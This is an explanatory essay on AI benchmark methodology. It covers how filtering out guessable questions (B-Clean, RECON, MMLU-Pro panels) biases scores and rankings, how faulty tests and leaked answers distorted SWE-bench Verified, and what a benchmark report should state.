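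A fairer comparison gives people and models the same evidence and asks questions where prior knowledge is of little help. Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) did this in *RECON* with questions about invented criminal, medical and financial cases. Engineering students and two models received the same short packets of evidence for 60 questions. The students' majority answer was right on 38, GPT-5.1 on 28 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 25. The students weren't experts, and a majority of three people has an advantage over one run of a model, but prior knowledge of the cases can't have decided the result.

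### Removing the questions that models can guess

Evaluators can remove the questions that models answer correctly without the evidence, instead of reporting a no-evidence score. Asadi and colleagues propose a strict version called B-Clean. They first run all the models without the images and remove every question that at least one model answered correctly. They then compare the models with images on the remaining questions.

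They applied B-Clean to three benchmarks, using GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It kept 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions, 514 of MedXpertQA-MM's 2,000 and 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042, removing 74% to 77% of each. MMMU-Pro's builders had already filtered out questions that text-only models could answer, which suggests that such filters go out of date quickly.

The last column of the table shows the alternative of keeping all the questions and subtracting the score without images.

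| Benchmark | Model | All questions | B-Clean questions | Gain from images, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 72.8% | 36.4 points |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 28.1 points |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 68.2% | 18.4 points |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 52.3% | 39.9 points |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 39.1% | 16.7 points |
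| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 41.1% | 21.7 points |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 36.7 points |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 22.1% | 18.6 points |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 15.4% | 17.7 points |

Gemini 3 Pro led every time, but the other two models changed places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that non-visual inference had partly inflated the original rankings.

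The new rankings depend on differences of only a few questions. GPT-5.1 trails by about 5 questions out of 428 on MMMU-Pro and leads by about 10 out of 514 on MedXpertQA-MM. A lead of 10 would be statistically significant only if there were no more than about 20 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Both models are near 40%, so there are probably many more such questions.

GPT-5.1 lost an eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro, but better guessing doesn't explain that lead. Without images, it scored slightly lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro (47.9% against 49.6%), and it gained more from seeing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is the odd one, because with images it got about 68% of both the kept and the removed questions right. One would expect it to do much better on the removed questions, since it had answered 858 of those 1,302 correctly without any image.

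GPT-5.1 answered 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images and 456 without, so at least 185 of its answers were right only when it had the image. B-Clean kept 37 of these questions and discarded at least 148 because Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered them correctly without the image. With B-Clean's filtering, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which makes it look as if the images had contributed very little.

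Reporting both scores on all the questions keeps this information. Ranking models by the gain gives the same order as B-Clean on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, and the original order on MMMU-Pro. But the gain can underrate a model that already knows many of the answers.

### What a filter selects

B-Clean removes a sound question whenever a model guesses the right answer. If three models each pick at random from five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so the filter would remove about half of a perfect five-option benchmark with three models and 89% with ten.

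Lucky guesses remove some sound questions, so the share of questions kept understates the share that were sound. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question and kept 26% of its questions. If luck removed 49% of the sound ones, about half of the original questions were sound. If the models always made the same lucky guesses, luck would have removed only 20% of the sound ones, and about a third of the original questions were sound.

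Losing sound questions at random makes a comparison less precise, but it doesn't make the remaining questions harder. The bias arises because every model might fail a question without the image for other reasons. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, although picking at random would still get about a fifth of them right (the benchmark's chance level is 22%). A model that ignored the image and repeated its earlier answer would get none right, because the filter kept only questions it had answered wrongly. A tempting wrong option that misleads a model both with and without the image also lowers the score. The 15.4% therefore doesn't measure how many microscope images GPT-5.1 can interpret.

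Filters also tend to keep questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that gives the true answer to one gets no credit for it. If 5 of 100 questions have wrong reference answers and a filter keeps 25 questions, it may keep all five, which would raise their share of the benchmark from 5% to 20%.

There is good evidence that the questions models fail are often faulty. In *OenoBench*, a benchmark about wine, Khudov (2026) reviewed 97 questions that all 16 tested models had answered wrongly. Khudov removed 54 for defects such as a wrong answer key or duplicate options, and another 9 as borderline cases. Similarly, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that filtering out questions that were easy for a chosen model left a disproportionate number on which human annotators disagreed.

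Rankings also became unstable in those experiments. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and most scores were so close that a few answers could change the models' order.

#### Models that vote on their own test

A model's score can fall when its own answers help decide which questions a benchmark keeps. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) studied filters in which a panel of models votes on each question. MMLU-Pro's builders, for example, removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. A model's vote matters only when the other votes don't settle the decision, and then a correct answer removes the question and a wrong answer keeps it. Li proves that a model's own vote therefore can't raise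 its score if the same answers are used for voting and scoring.

The penalty can be large on a small panel. In Li's simulations with eight voters, it averaged 4.1 points on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench and 6.5 points on MMLU. With 96 voters on BigCodeBench, it fell to 0.4 points.

B-Clean filters questions using the models' answers without images but scores the models with images, so the proof doesn't establish whether filtering raises or lowers their scores. It may still lower them. When Li filtered questions using panels' answers to one prompt format and scored the panels on another, about a third of the penalty remained. A new model not used in the filtering could therefore have an advantage, and Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing such models on B-Clean questions.

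Li also checked whether older models rank differently on the questions that MMLU-Pro retained from MMLU. Of 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order, compared with 16 to 39 for random sets of questions of the same size. But among models that scored at least 30% on the retained questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is no more than random selection produces. Most of the reordering was among models close to the 25% chance level. The B-Clean scores on MicroVQA are also close to chance, so the ranking they give is weak evidence about which model is better at vision.

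#### Milder filters

A filter loses fewer sound questions if it removes a question only after more than one correct guess. Moharir and colleagues removed a RECON question only if at least two of three models answered it correctly without the case file. If the models picked at random from five options, this rule would remove 10% of sound questions, compared with 49% if one correct answer were enough. The rule also keeps questions that only one model knows, which can give that model an advantage.

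The RECON filter removed the 190 of 1,604 questions (11.8%) that at least two of three models had answered correctly without the case files. The paper reports 5.7% accuracy without the files on the remaining questions, and calls these scores "a downward-biased floor by construction". If 5.7% is the average for the three models, they averaged between 13% and 17% on the full set. The prompt also told the models to abstain if they weren't confident, so the filter may have missed some questions they could have guessed.

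*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) uses another mild rule, which removes a question if the average score without its image is at least two-thirds. This rule and a filter for questions that every model answered correctly together removed 30% of the items across 43 benchmarks. The share removed ranged from zero on 14 benchmarks to 78% on ScienceQA.

Even a strict filter can't establish how a model answered the questions that remain. A model may guess wrongly in the run without the image, then ignore the image in the next run and guess correctly. When Ben-Levi and colleagues used B-Clean's criterion to label answers as image-based for training their probes, the probes became substantially less accurate. The labels could have been worse, or the answers could just have been harder to classify.

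### Keeping the guessable questions in a separate group

Khudov chose to keep the guessable questions in *OenoBench* and report them separately. A panel of three models flagged 1,601 of the 3,266 questions as answerable without the source fact. All 16 models scored 26.6 to 39.6 points higher on these than on the other 1,665. Khudov argues that removing the flagged questions would have discarded almost half of the benchmark and biased the rest towards what the panel didn't know.

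Khudov interprets the other 1,665 questions as a test of reasoning from the source. But Khudov doesn't say that the models received the source when they answered, and mentions only the questions and a one-letter reply when describing the test. If they didn't have the source, the roughly 70% that Claude Opus 4.7 and o3 scored on those questions came from prior knowledge, inference or luck. The gap would then reflect the difference between well-known and less familiar facts, and wouldn't measure reading.

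The selection also explains part of the gap, since the panel used models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, which were also in the test. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the rest, because the average gap was 25 to 32 points within each of the three higher difficulty levels.

Whether a question needs its source also depends on who is answering. In a sample of 50 questions, the panel counted about 83% as answerable without the source, while the human reviewer counted about 12%. Picking at random from four options would get 25% right, so the reviewer presumably counted the questions they could answer from knowledge. A wine expert's opinion about which questions require reading is therefore a poor guide to which ones a model needs the source to answer.

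### When recall is a strength

Many users only want correct answers, so recall helps them. A programmer benefits from a model that can recall a library's release notes, and a doctor from one that can recall which diseases are common. Ranking models by their gain from the evidence would penalize those that answer more questions correctly without it. In the table of invented scores, D remains the better choice for anyone whose questions resemble the benchmark's, even when E gains more from the passages.

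This argument works only if the same knowledge helps the model answer users' questions. General knowledge of a programming library does, but a memorized answer to a particular test question doesn't. Clues in the answer options don't help either, because users rarely supply options. Leaked answers and option clues therefore weaken both the claim that the model reads and the claim that it answers correctly, while general knowledge weakens only the claim that it reads.

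Average accuracy can also hide failures on the cases where reading matters most. If 95 of 100 scans are normal, a model that always answers "normal" is right 95% of the time but misses all five abnormal scans. Evaluators can detect this by reporting accuracy separately on questions whose evidence contradicts the most likely answer.

### SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, grading errors and recall affected the same tasks. The benchmark has 500 tasks based on real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code and writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having engineers review tasks from an older benchmark, and withdrew its support in February 2026.

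OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail that the task description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, so they rejected working fixes. Others checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify.

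The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones a model had trouble with. Still, 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass them from the supplied material alone, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure real improvement.

OpenAI also looked for leaked answers. It had GPT-5 repeatedly question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them while questioning the models, so OpenAI used another model to check whether this had happened in the strongest cases.

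The two errors combine in one task, whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 passed, and it recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The description didn't establish that the fix needed the parameter, so this was a lucky answer in the sense used here. A model that worked carefully from the description could write a working fix and still fail the tests.

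Faulty tests lower the scores of models that rely on the description, and leaked fixes help other models pass those same tests. The two errors therefore don't cancel out, and they can change the models' rankings as well as their scores.

Leakage can also undermine claims about progress. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, 6.2% of the benchmark, that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The best score had risen by six points in the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 31 tasks earlier models had solved, or estimate how much leakage added to any score, but recall on a few dozen tasks could produce a six-point rise.

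Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Removing the tasks that models remember would have fixed only part of the problem, because tasks with faulty tests would have stayed in the benchmark unless a model remembered the fix.

### What a benchmark report should state

A claim that a model reads its evidence needs more support than a single score. A report that makes this claim should include:

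- **Scores with and without the evidence, on all the questions.** The report should give the chance level, the exact prompts and the number of declined answers in each run.
- **Counts for individual questions.** Readers need to know how many the model got right only with the evidence, only without it, both times and neither time.
- **Tests with changed evidence.** The report should say how often answers followed a decisive edit and how often they stayed the same after a harmless one.
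- **The quality of the questions and the grading.** People should check a sample for wrong keys, insufficient evidence and grading errors, and include questions that models answered correctly as well as ones they missed.
- **Any filtering.** This means the rule, the models that voted, the number of questions removed, and the scores before and after. Compared models that helped choose the questions need a clear label.
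- **Dates.** If the questions were public before a model's training data ended, the report should say so.

A claim that one model reads better than another also needs a margin of error for the difference in their gains. A comparison with experts needs a description of the evidence the experts saw and their results without it.

For an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions like the canal item, a report could summarize the main results like this: "The model answered 820 questions correctly with the passages and 450 without them. It answered 400 correctly only with the passage and 30 only without it. When we changed the passage to support a different answer, the model gave the new answer 88% of the time. It kept its answer after 97% of harmless edits. Two people checked 200 of the grades and found four errors." These results would support a claim that the model usually reads such passages, which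 a score of 82% alone would not.
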